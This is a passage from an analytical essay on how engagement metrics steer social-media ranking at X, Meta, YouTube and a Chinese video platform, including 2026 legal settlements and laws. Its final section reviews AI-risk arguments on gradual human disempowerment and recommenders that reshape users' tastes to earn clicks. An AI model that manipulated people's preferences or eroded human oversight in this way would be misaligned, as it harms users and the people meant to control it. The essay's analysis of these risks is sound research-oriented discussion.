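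However, the tilt is older than Musk's ownership, although he may have strengthened it. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier study found that the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) also cites evidence of right-leaning amplification from before the code's release. The experiment ended ten months before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, so it can't show what he did after that.

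The heavy weight on replies could tilt the feed without anyone intending it. Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users about their values in autumn 2024 and compared their answers with the values expressed in their feeds. The posts of followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ones the ranking promoted tended to express values that users did not share, with a correlation of −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans.

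The researchers suggest that people often reply to posts they object to, and that the ranking then shows them more such posts. Democrats liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but replied slightly more often to posts that did not. Republicans replied to posts a little closer to their own views. This fits the pattern well, but the evidence is limited to 961 actions by 149 people, only about 65 of which were replies if the share was 6.8 percent.

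Unlike the chronological feed, the ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the two differ in which posts they can show as well as in how they order them, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also notes. If popular posts across X are more conservative than those from the accounts a user follows, adding them will move the feed to the right under almost any set of weights. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement overall were closer to Republicans' values. But they measured the mismatch only among posts from followed accounts, so posts from other accounts can't explain all of it.

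The tilt in 2023 was probably mostly a by-product of ranking by engagement on a platform where conservative posts drew strong responses from both supporters and opponents. The evidence that someone ordered it is weak. But Musk could have lowered the weight on replies at any time, and he had said that users should not regret what they saw.

### The Grok-based system

In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranking system. It uses a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, to predict users' responses from their past behaviour. X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", PPC Land reported, but the final score is still a weighted sum of predicted actions. The release left out the weights, which X had published in 2023.

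Wiedemann argued that Musk no longer needed to have his views programmed into the ranking, because the model had learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That is possible, but learning from users' behaviour was not new, since the 2023 system did it too. Narayanan warned at the time, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that data matter much more than code. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, and reading the code alone doesn't reveal what a model has learned.

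X published its ranking weights, filters and settings in August 2026. The release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Most of the figures below come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of that code. The "not interested" figure comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, who follows each release.

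| Predicted response | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second spent viewing | 0.004 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post, if user and author follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply now counted as much as ten likes, down from 27. The higher weight for people who follow each other resembles Facebook's closeness multiplier, but it applies only to replies, so a friend's photo that nobody will reply to gains almost nothing. X also multiplied the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, a much milder reduction than the 0.3 multiplier Facebook could apply in 2018.

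Viewing time can add more to a post's score than the chance of a like, even though its weight is so low that 125 seconds equal one like. This is because the system multiplies the weight for a like by the small probability that the person will like the post. A post that someone will probably view for ten seconds gets 0.04 from viewing time, while a 5 percent chance of a like adds 0.025. To tell which responses matter most, outsiders would need the typical predictions as well as a complete list of weights.

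"Not interested" is the closest thing to regret in the new score. By December its weight had grown to −55.72, according to Mick, but the weight for a like had also risen, to 0.708, so "not interested" went from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. People press it when a post fails to interest them, but they more often regret posts that held their attention. X's feed has a place for a survey, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* doesn't describe any part of the score that predicts the answers.

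Publishing the weights also shows producers what to aim for. Mick turns each release into advice for people who post on X. X has been adding labels for posts in which users beg for replies or copied links, and for replies written by AI. A post labelled as reply bait is supposed to lose its points for predicted replies, but one of the switches that control this penalty is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the penalty was in force. X has also built, but left switched off, a measure it calls "negativity", which would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70 percent if they drew unusually many reposts or link clicks.

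Readers of the code cannot confirm that X runs what it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to release the entire codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers check it against the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

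That same week, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed an error in its recommendations. The error may have filled people's feeds with posts from accounts they didn't follow and made the app more of a "battleground". If so, some of what users attributed to the owner's policy was caused by the error.

In October Musk announced that X was working on models to predict more accurately how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. X had not explained how much these predictions would count in ranking, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Average time on X in the US has risen by almost 40 percent since about July, while time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok has hardly changed, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej*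 (2026). The analyst considered the football World Cup, the US elections and international tensions, found that none of them explained the rise by itself, and did not rule out a fault in the data. X has not published how much of the added time its users regret.

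## Attempts to limit engagement targets, and the pressure of rivals

Reducing the time that users regret spending on a platform may mean accepting that they spend less time there overall. YouTube and Facebook both voluntarily gave up some engagement. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's decision to stop rewarding angry reactions reduced use little or not at all in the end. Around the end of 2017, Facebook also began showing fewer viral videos, which reduced use by 50 million hours a day. That restraint didn't last, and by 2020 Meta was adding Reels to Instagram.

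The limits that reduced engagement only slightly survived, but the one that reduced it more did not last once a rival was offering what Facebook had cut. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and a limit can also fail for reasons unrelated to rivals.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, tried to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late. The platform promoted these clips to a random tenth of its users for a week, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results.

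Like TikTok, the platform ranks videos by a weighted score of predicted responses. For the campaign it added a constant to the score of each reminder:

score = usual score + b

The constant b applied only to users in the treatment group, between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until they had received one reminder. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, and the boost replaced at most one of them.

During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time overall. Yet only 18.48 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.26 percent of the control group. If the whole effect came from the additional 16.22 percent of the treatment group who received one, it must have been about six times as large for them (1 ÷ 0.1622 ≈ 6.2). Luo and colleagues estimate that these people watched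 93 percent more late at night.

The rise is hard to dispute, though it is startling for one short clip. The two groups had behaved alike the week before, and people who never opened the app at night showed no difference.

The cause is less certain, but Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity-related videos than they would have liked. It had little chance of finding this out, because users can't respond to videos they never see. On this account, use rose during the campaign because the reminders brought people's feeds closer to their tastes, and it stayed higher after the boost ended because the ranking system had learned from their responses. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week afterwards. Overall use stayed up by about 1 percent for six weeks before the difference faded.

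The treated users kept getting more videos about games, anime and sports, which the researchers found to be related to celebrity videos in people's earlier viewing, and fewer about books, cars and news. But celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.58 percent in the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share of games rose by 3.89 percent. If the system had detected an interest in celebrities that it had previously missed, one might expect the celebrity share to rise more than the games share. Perhaps some users got into the habit of staying up late, and people watch more games and anime at two in the morning. Luo and colleagues reject several explanations based on users alone because the effects outlasted the campaign and spread across 38 categories, but a habit of staying up could also have lasting effects across many categories.

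On either explanation, the company had tried to reduce late-night viewing without changing what its ranking rewarded. The reminder was another video competing for attention, and the system treated responses to it like responses to any other video. If the company had subtracted points for minutes watched after 1 a.m., the ranking would have favoured videos that people were willing to turn off. The company would then have earned less from adverts, shopping and gifts to live-streamers, all of which depend on people using the platform.

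### The 2026 trials

American courts have started to make engagement more expensive for companies. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a combined $6 million against them, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta takes in that much from advertising in about 13 minutes, so the award gave neither company much reason to change. The larger threat was that other juries would agree, because many individuals and school districts had similar claims.

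The day before, a jury in New Mexico had imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for breaking the state's consumer law. In August a court there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day.

That same month California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing features that addict children. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company cared most about how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental health. He told the court that Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). His account fits Adam Mosseri's testimony in the antitrust case that Instagram fights for gains of 0.01 percent, though Béjar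 was describing the company's general priorities, not a numerical target.

Jurors might have learned more about such targets from Mark Zuckerberg, but Meta settled before he testified. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, thinks the company wanted to avoid his testimony and the release of more damaging internal evidence. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes her saying she would have preferred the trial to continue.

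### What Meta agreed to limit

Meta announced its settlement with the states on 26 August, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day. She first pressed the lawyers on the details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and took effect on 27 August. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

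The agreement gives teenagers a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, which they can relax only with a parent's permission. By default it also locks them out between midnight and 6 a.m. and mutes most notifications during school hours. Private messages don't count toward the limit. Most of the terms run for ten years, but the daily limit and the night block run for only five years unless Meta's rivals adopt similar ones.

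A daily limit does not change the target metric. If a teenager spends 50 minutes a day on Instagram, better recommendations can still add 70 minutes before the limit takes effect. Béjar told Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, that the limit was like allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day, which would still be bad for them "because of what's getting delivered". The comparison is too harsh for a feed that may include a friend's holiday photos, but he is right that the limit treats all scrolling alike.

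Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours either. PPC Land points out that this gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers toward long videos, and creators may also try to exploit it, as many did with YouTube's ten-minute rule for adverts. The settlement's drafters evidently expected this, because they excluded compilations of short clips and videos padded with silence or a still image from the exemption. They also barred Meta from recommending a long video to a teenager who has just reached the limit. But the rules against padding don't cover a 22-minute video that is dull but not padded.

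Meta must also interrupt teenagers with a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and with longer pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. These resemble the Chinese platform's sleep reminders, but they may work better because they stop the feed instead of competing for a place in it. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform. If the auditor checks only whether teenagers briefly put the phone down, it could miss an effect like the one in China, which appeared in total use over several weeks.

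The settlement comes closest to changing the ranking system by requiring Meta to let teenagers make their home feed chronological, with posts only from accounts they follow or have friended. Meta must offer this option by late December and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that few users change their default settings. She also objected that the option doesn't apply outside the home feed, where Meta also recommends videos. Reels already take up most of Americans' time on Instagram, so a teenager could choose the chronological feed and still spend most of the two hours on strangers' videos.

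Rosenblat doubts that a chronological feed is the best alternative and would prefer to let users choose the topics and people they want to see. The 2020 experiment on Facebook offers some support for her doubt, since the chronological feeds contained more content from untrustworthy sources.

The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix for *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). New posts still load without the user asking for them. Teenagers can turn off autoplay, but most will presumably leave it on, for the reason Rosenblat gives.

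### Payments that depend on rivals

About 30 percent of the main payments depend on what other companies do. According to Meta (2026), the states will receive this money, roughly $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. The settlement's schedule puts the sum at $5.02 billion. PPC Land found that the text also requires Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to adopt the limits, although Meta's public appeal named only YouTube and TikTok. If a state's conditions are still unmet after ten years, Meta keeps that state's share.

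Meta justified the condition by saying that teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". It had an interest in that claim, having just defeated the FTC by arguing that TikTok and YouTube were its direct competitors. But in John List's experiment for the antitrust case, people he paid to use Instagram less turned disproportionately to TikTok and YouTube, which supports the claim at least for them.

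An example shows why Meta would want its rivals to have limits too. Suppose one teenager spends 120 minutes a day on Instagram and 30 on TikTok, and another spends 30 on Instagram and 120 on TikTok. Suppose also that an app with a limit locks each teenager out after 60 minutes a day, and that half the lost time moves to the other app.

| Minutes a day for both teenagers together | No limits | Limit on Instagram only | Limits on both |
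|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 150 | 90 | 120 |
| TikTok | 150 | 180 | 120 |
| Total | 300 | 270 | 240 |

If only Instagram has a limit, it loses 60 minutes and TikTok gains 30. If TikTok has a limit too, Instagram loses only 30 minutes, because the teenager who prefers TikTok now spends more time on Instagram. The two teenagers' total time on the apps also falls by 60 minutes instead of 30. So Meta and the states both have reasons to want limits on TikTok, although Meta's reasons are partly commercial. If teenagers spent the freed time playing football or video games, Instagram would gain much less from TikTok's limit.

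Meta still accepted a two-hour limit without waiting for its rivals. Competition therefore didn't prevent it from giving up some engagement, at least when the alternative was a trial in which, by its own estimate, penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought such a sum unlikely, if not impossible, but Meta had good reason to fear a much smaller one. It would not accept a stricter limit alone, but if its rivals join, it will reduce the limit to one hour per app and extend the night block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

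The stricter limit is also weaker than it sounds because, according to PPC Land, the total for Meta's apps would remain two hours. Someone who spends two hours on Instagram alone would lose an hour, but someone who spends an hour each on Instagram and Facebook would not be affected.

Meta told Ortutay and colleagues that it had designed the agreement to give the rest of the industry an incentive to follow. The incentive works mainly through the states. New Jersey, for example, will receive at least $525 million and could receive more than $752 million, so its attorney general has a stake of some $227 million in what Meta's competitors do. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) calls this a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it. Philip Yannella, a privacy lawyer who spoke to Fortune (2026), thought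 it was a shrewd tactic.

The condition is odd, since Meta owes another $5 billion if it is met. Perhaps limits on TikTok and YouTube are worth that much to Meta over a decade. Or perhaps its executives doubted that Meta would ever have to pay, and agreed to the extra money because it raised the headline figure at little expected cost. The settlement doesn't show which motive they had, and they could easily have had both.

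Two days after the settlement, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had not said whether they would adopt similar limits. Swift (2026) reported that attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, acknowledged that the deal's success depended on whether it led to an industry standard.

TikTok made its first move about a month later, by settling with Alabama. The settlement copied some of Meta's wording, but Keller considers its product commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Meta's deal instead pays states to get strict limits on its rivals.

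Another clause in Meta's agreement requires a state to relax Meta's terms if it gives TikTok, YouTube or Snap easier ones on time limits, age checks or audits. Meta included the clause to avoid a handicap against its rivals, but it also allows one lenient deal to lower the standard for two companies. Alabama, which signed both settlements, may be the first state where this is tested.

The public may learn little about how much difference the limits make. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, expects the full audit reports to stay confidential. The auditor must publish summaries, but the first is due in late 2027 at the earliest. The auditor's job is to check Meta's compliance, so its reports are unlikely to show how many of the lost hours went to TikTok.

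### Laws on ranked feeds

A law can apply to every platform at once, so that no platform has to fear losing users to a competitor without limits. Governments have differed in how far they interfere with ranking itself. Australia bars children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms, and by August 2026 Meta had removed access to 756,000 accounts there. Such a ban keeps children away from the ranking system but does not change it for older users.

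In July 2026 the European Commission also issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, through addictive design. PPC Land reports that the Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or roughly what Meta has guaranteed the American states over ten years. The preliminary findings don't require Meta to change anything, and the Commission could impose a fine only with a final decision.

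California has gone further than the settlement with Meta, under which teenagers have to switch the ranking off themselves. The state's Assembly Bill 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September, will ban personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16 from 1 January 2027. No legislator voted against it. Platforms face penalties of up to $50,000 for each child affected, and parents can't consent to an exception, according to Google's complaint.

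Google sued on 4 November to stop the state from enforcing these rules against YouTube. Meta's argument that a company can't hold back alone doesn't apply here, because the law also covers YouTube's competitors. In November 2025, nine months before it called for an industry-wide standard, Meta had joined Google in challenging an earlier California law on children's feeds. Fear of rivals may explain why companies won't limit engagement on their own, but it can't fully explain why they fight limits that apply to everyone. They may object to losing revenue, to these particular rules, or to any state control over how they rank videos.

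Google has also asked the court to block enforcement only against YouTube (Rijo, 2026, *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube*). If Google won, YouTube could keep recommending videos to 14-year-olds based on their viewing while other apps had to stop, at least until they brought their own cases.

### Whether choosing the next video is publishing

Google's main argument is that Section 230 overrides California's law. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post, and Google says that choosing which video to show next is a publisher's work. Google also says the ban on personalised feeds violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It doesn't make this second argument about autoplay, perhaps because it is harder to argue that starting a video automatically expresses a message.

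Courts have recently been sceptical of both arguments. In April 2026 Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about the design of Meta's apps. In August a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, and Google's challenge to the earlier California law failed at the preliminary stage. Neither ruling settles whether Section 230 overrides AB 1709, which may be why Google now puts that argument first.

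Private settlements largely avoid these questions. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jackson it was unclear whether even users whose access Meta restricts could challenge its deal in court. Keller sees settlements as a workaround that lets states obtain by agreement what the First Amendment might forbid them to require. Settlements also appeal to platforms, which can negotiate the terms, as Meta did with long videos.

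If choosing the next video is publishing, the choice is YouTube's own, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ranking system only gives people what they want. An editor who puts a murder on the front page may know that readers like murder stories, but the editor still decided to put it there. It is nonetheless legally coherent for Google to claim the decision as its own and deny that California may penalize it, because Section 230 was written to let services arrange other people's material without taking on all of a publisher's liability.

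The comparison with an editor is imperfect because nobody at YouTube picks the next video for a particular child, and in most cases nobody there has watched it. A model picks it by predicting what the child will click, finish and rate highly. People at YouTube decide which responses the model should predict, how much each should count and which kinds of video to demote. If those decisions make YouTube a publisher, its editorial policy is largely its target metric and the exceptions its leaders have made to it.

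## What the cases share, where they differ, and who set the direction

In each of the main cases, leaders stated an aim and then gave the ranking system something easier to count.

| Case | Stated aim | Target metric | Change on the platform | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube from 2012 | Viewers who are happier with what they watch | Watch time | Longer videos, more gaming, less short animation | Added satisfaction ratings from 2015 and demoted borderline videos from 2019 |
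| Facebook from 2018 | More meaningful contact with friends and family | MSI points | Less traffic for publishers, more reward for hostile posts | Repaired the ranking of civic and health posts in 2020 but held back a wider repair |
| Facebook and Instagram from 2020 | In public, connecting friends; inside Meta, matching TikTok | Mainly time spent | Strangers' videos displaced friends' posts | Retreated briefly in 2022, then expanded Reels |
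| X from 2023 | Time that users don't regret | Time on X, pursued through a score that favoured replies | More activists and less news in the ranked feed than in the chronological one | Had cut the weight on replies by 2026 |

Some metrics matched the companies' aims better than others. Watch time was a reasonable guide to part of what YouTube's leaders wanted, since people usually leave a misleading video quickly. Facebook's MSI gave a long insult the same points as a long message of condolence, and X's published score had no term for regret. The metric for Reels fitted the aim that Meta's executives discussed among themselves quite well, but that aim differed from what Meta told users.

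### How ranking changes what producers make

Much of the change came through producers, who saw what the ranking rewarded and supplied more of it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between creators who compete for a recommendation. Each creator decides how much quality, q, to put into a post and how much gaming, g. Gaming means tricks such as clickbait or insults, which raise engagement but make the post worse for the user. In a simple version with two creators,

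engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + 0.1g

user's benefit = q − g + 0.5

The 0.5 is what a user gets from a post that took no effort, and a recommendation is worth 1 to the creator. The platform recommends the post with the higher engagement. A post with a negative benefit to users can't win the recommendation, because users won't look at anything that leaves them worse off than doing something else.

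A unit of gaming raises engagement as much as a unit of quality does, but costs a tenth as much to produce. Creators therefore use as much gaming as users will tolerate, and add quality only so that they can use more. Users tolerate 0.5 units of gaming in a post with no quality, and creators must add a unit of quality for each further unit of gaming. Neither of the two creators can settle on a fixed post, because the other could beat it with slightly more of both. In equilibrium, each creator chooses a post at random, and a post's chance of winning the recommendation equals its cost.

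| Post | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Cost, and chance of winning | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moderate effort | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Most effort | 0.86 | 1.36 | 2.23 | 1.0 | 0 |

The highest-quality posts are also the most manipulative, and the user gains nothing from them. The user benefits only when both creators use less than 0.5 units of gaming, which happens about once in 400 times. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would have no reason to make an effort and the user would get 0.5 every time.

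This result doesn't justify recommending YouTube videos at random, because it depends on effortless posts having some value and on all users having the same tolerance for gaming. When there are two kinds of user, ranking by engagement can leave them better off than random choice.

If creators' posts stay the same, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement by construction, so an A/B test will favour it. But when users differ widely in what they tolerate, each creator aims at one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can then produce more engagement once creators have adapted. A company could therefore reject a better ranking because its tests ended before creators responded. *Crowding Out the Truth?*, which models how MSI and users' behaviour affect each other, finds a trade-off between engagement and users'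 welfare, but when the model includes creators, a platform may end up with less of both.

Immorlica and colleagues also suggest that platforms publish their metrics, as Twitter did. Creators who know the weights waste less effort working out how to game them and can put more into quality. In the example, if gaming took no effort, the average quality of a recommended post would rise from 0.56 to 0.67, as high as ranking by quality itself would achieve. However, users would be no better off, because creators would use the extra quality to offset more gaming. The rise in quality is therefore a weak reason to publish the weights. Better reasons include letting outsiders compare the weights with the owner's promises.

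The evidence that quality and gaming go together is weak. In survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, angrier political tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.09 in the ranked feed and 0.14 in the chronological one. The researchers used likes as a proxy for quality, but a like is also a form of engagement, and people may like a tweet because it is angry.

Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, start from the more favourable assumption that the platform can recognise quality and reward it with attention. Creators work harder when more people will see the result, so the platform can benefit from showing some people videos they don't want. Suppose it shows a cook's video to 100 people with no interest in cooking, and each loses one unit of attention. If the larger audience leads the cook to work harder, and 1,000 regular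 viewers each gain 0.2 units, users as a group are 100 units better off. The platform can then show the regular viewers more adverts before they leave.

The model predicts that such "attention subsidies" will be uneven. Creators below a certain ability get no attention, while those just above it get a lot, a jump that Chen and colleagues call an "attention cliff". Niche subjects have few viewers to make the subsidy worthwhile, and whole categories can disappear. When adverts become more profitable, the platform has more reason to pay its best creators in money and to stop showing their work to people who don't want it, which would be a rare case of better advertising making a feed more relevant. But the model leaves out the problem Facebook had with MSI. Creators in the model can raise their score only by making something better, whereas real platforms have to infer quality from engagement,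 which creators can also raise in other ways.

Cheaper production could make that problem worse. *After One-Click Video* (2026) considers producers who design videos to do well in a platform's trial of new material, which mostly tests the cover and the first three seconds. In its toy model, if new content triples and all the additional videos just pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7 percent of the top pool. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but any fixed test will become less informative as more producers design for it.

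Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, shows posters what spreads, and gradually changes what is available to everyone. Clementson uses this to explain how ranking could seriously harm the supply of posts even though experiments on Facebook and X found mixed effects on readers' opinions.

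The comparison with selection fits these cases better than the usual explanation that producers changed their minds. The mix of content on a platform can change without any producer doing anything new, if some producers grow and others give up. For example, Facebook's ranking seems to have helped Polish parties that already attacked their opponents, while American pages about subjects other than politics posted less. Researchers who follow the same producers for years can miss this kind of change.

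Selection can also begin with users. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a loop in which users' responses raise a post's rank and the higher rank brings more responses. Giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation in their model, which is close to what Facebook's data scientists found when they looked at reshares.

### Four explanations of the direction

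Hostile politics on Facebook after 2018 is the best evidence that accumulated ranking choices can become a platform's strategy. No leader asked for it, and the company's researchers had to learn from political parties what the parties were doing to get attention. When Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts, less false content spread, so the ranking was causing part of the problem and not just reflecting what people wanted to share. Reels fits this explanation worst. A series of small ranking changes could not have produced it, because someone had to approve billions in spending and accept a loss of advertising revenue.

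Accumulated choices explain how a direction begins better than why it lasts. By 2020 Mark Zuckerberg knew about the harm from downstream MSI and, according to Anna Stepanov's memo, would not extend the fix if it lowered MSI by much. This case best supports the claim that leaders kept a metric knowing its effects. YouTube's use of clicks in 2011 supports it least, because its leaders saw what clicks rewarded and replaced them within seven months.

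Users' demand explains a good deal about Reels. People were moving to TikTok before Meta offered anything similar, and those who got Reels spent far more time on Instagram. Demand explains politics on X least convincingly, because people there did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose for them. A model by Immorlica and colleagues may help explain why people view posts they don't prefer. Users in the model look at every post that leaves them no worse off than doing something else, so their attention shows only that they found the post tolerable.

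Reels are also the strongest evidence for the claim that rivals left leaders no choice. Demand and competition are hard to separate here, because TikTok could take Meta's users only by showing them something they liked. But competition still mattered, since without TikTok, Meta could have offered less recommended video and kept most of its users, even if they would have enjoyed more. YouTube's billion-hour goal supports the claim least. Its leaders chose the deadline partly for how the year sounded, which they would have been unlikely to do if rivals had left them no choice.

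These explanations can all be partly right, since they explain different parts of each case. Competition from TikTok may explain why Meta became more concerned about how much time people spent on its platforms, but it can't explain why Facebook gave a long comment, even an insulting one, thirty times as many points as a like. Users' tastes can't explain that either. In the 2020 experiment, people with a chronological feed saw less incivility than people with the ranked one, although the two groups were similar and had similar friends.

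The explanation that leaders set a platform's direction by deciding to keep a metric fits the most cases: YouTube before 2019, Facebook from 2019, and X since researchers began to publish what its ranking did. But the evidence of what leaders knew is much better for Facebook than for the others. For YouTube it comes mainly from anonymous employees, and for X it is an inference from research that Musk may never have read.

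### Delegated execution and delegated goals

Leaders of all large companies delegate execution. For example, a chief executive may tell a team to make videos load faster and let the team find the means, but still decide whether speed is worth having. Leaders delegate the choice of goals as well when they let a metric determine what the company should aim for. This can happen without the software having any wishes of its own, as long as the company follows the metric whenever it conflicts with the stated aim and nobody has to defend the outcome.

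At first, YouTube's leaders delegated only execution, since they argued for months before choosing watch time as the goal. By early 2014 they had nearly delegated the goal as well, because they took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers and the billion-hour goal was crowding out nearly everything else. They never delegated it completely. In 2015 they demoted tabloid videos, accepting some loss of watch time, and began to survey viewers.

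The change is easier to date at Facebook, where it had happened by April 2020. That month, Zuckerberg himself decided whether to correct MSI's side effects, but he based the decision on MSI. He and the board reversed this in late 2021, when they ordered the company to demote sensitive subjects despite the downsides.

Meta's leaders themselves decided that Reels would compete with TikTok for people's time, and they paid for the result. They then used a ranking system to carry out the plan. Meta arguably took its goal from a competitor, as companies did long before they had recommenders.

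X failed differently. Musk's goal was time that users wouldn't regret, but the company failed to turn regret into something the ranking could predict, and the published score never included it. From 2023, the weights on likes, replies and other signals therefore determined which kinds of time the system optimized for, without Musk having to hand the choice of goal to anyone.

### What writers on AI risk take from recommenders

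*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, the institutions will have less reason to serve people. Competition will also push companies to give AI systems more authority, because companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to competitors that don't. All of this could happen even if every system does exactly what its operators specified.

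Kulveit and colleagues use recommenders as one of their early examples. They write that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that more capable AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses much faster. They also compare creators who study a recommender's quirks with future artists and writers who work mainly for an audience of AI systems.

The platform cases support part of the argument. They show companies using better and better tools to pursue a poor measure of people's interests, and Meta abandoning much of its stated purpose under pressure from a rival. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits which sacrifice something valuable will work badly unless widely adopted. Meta's settlement with the states reflects the same worry, since about $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting some of the same changes.

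But the cases don't test the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about what happens when AI ends institutions' dependence on people. Platforms still need people to watch and to make most of the content. When users stopped posting or left for TikTok, Meta had to respond.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that both assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Facebook's case gives some reason to doubt that technology would advance so smoothly as people lost power. If its ranking discouraged personal posts, as one employee suspected, the system was reducing the supply of material it depended on, and the company had to find something else to fill the feed.

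In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users than by learning what they like, because people with predictable tastes are easier to please. He thought this might favour extreme political views, because people who hold them click more predictably.

Whether changing a person's tastes improves a system's results depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. Suppose a varied feed draws 10 clicks a day from someone indefinitely, while a narrower feed draws 8 a day for the first 30 days and 15 a day after that, once the person's tastes have narrowed. A system that chooses by predicting the next click will pick the varied feed, but one that maximizes clicks over 90 days will pick the narrow feed, which draws 1,140 clicks (30 × 8 + 60 × 15) against 900.

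Most recommenders only predict users' responses. De Pasquale and colleagues write that reinforcement learning, which can train a system to plan over many steps, is still largely experimental in recommenders. YouTube is at least a partial exception, since the system its engineers described in 2024 also counts satisfaction from later viewing. That system could in principle raise its score by making people easier to satisfy. Launch rules might have a similar effect even when the software only predicts the next click. If a ranking change makes people's tastes more predictable within a two-week test, their engagement rises and the company launches the change.

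Russell described a real incentive, but the experiments on X, Facebook and YouTube-style recommendations offer little evidence that it has changed people on the scale he feared. None of these experiments could have detected an effect that took years to develop, though.

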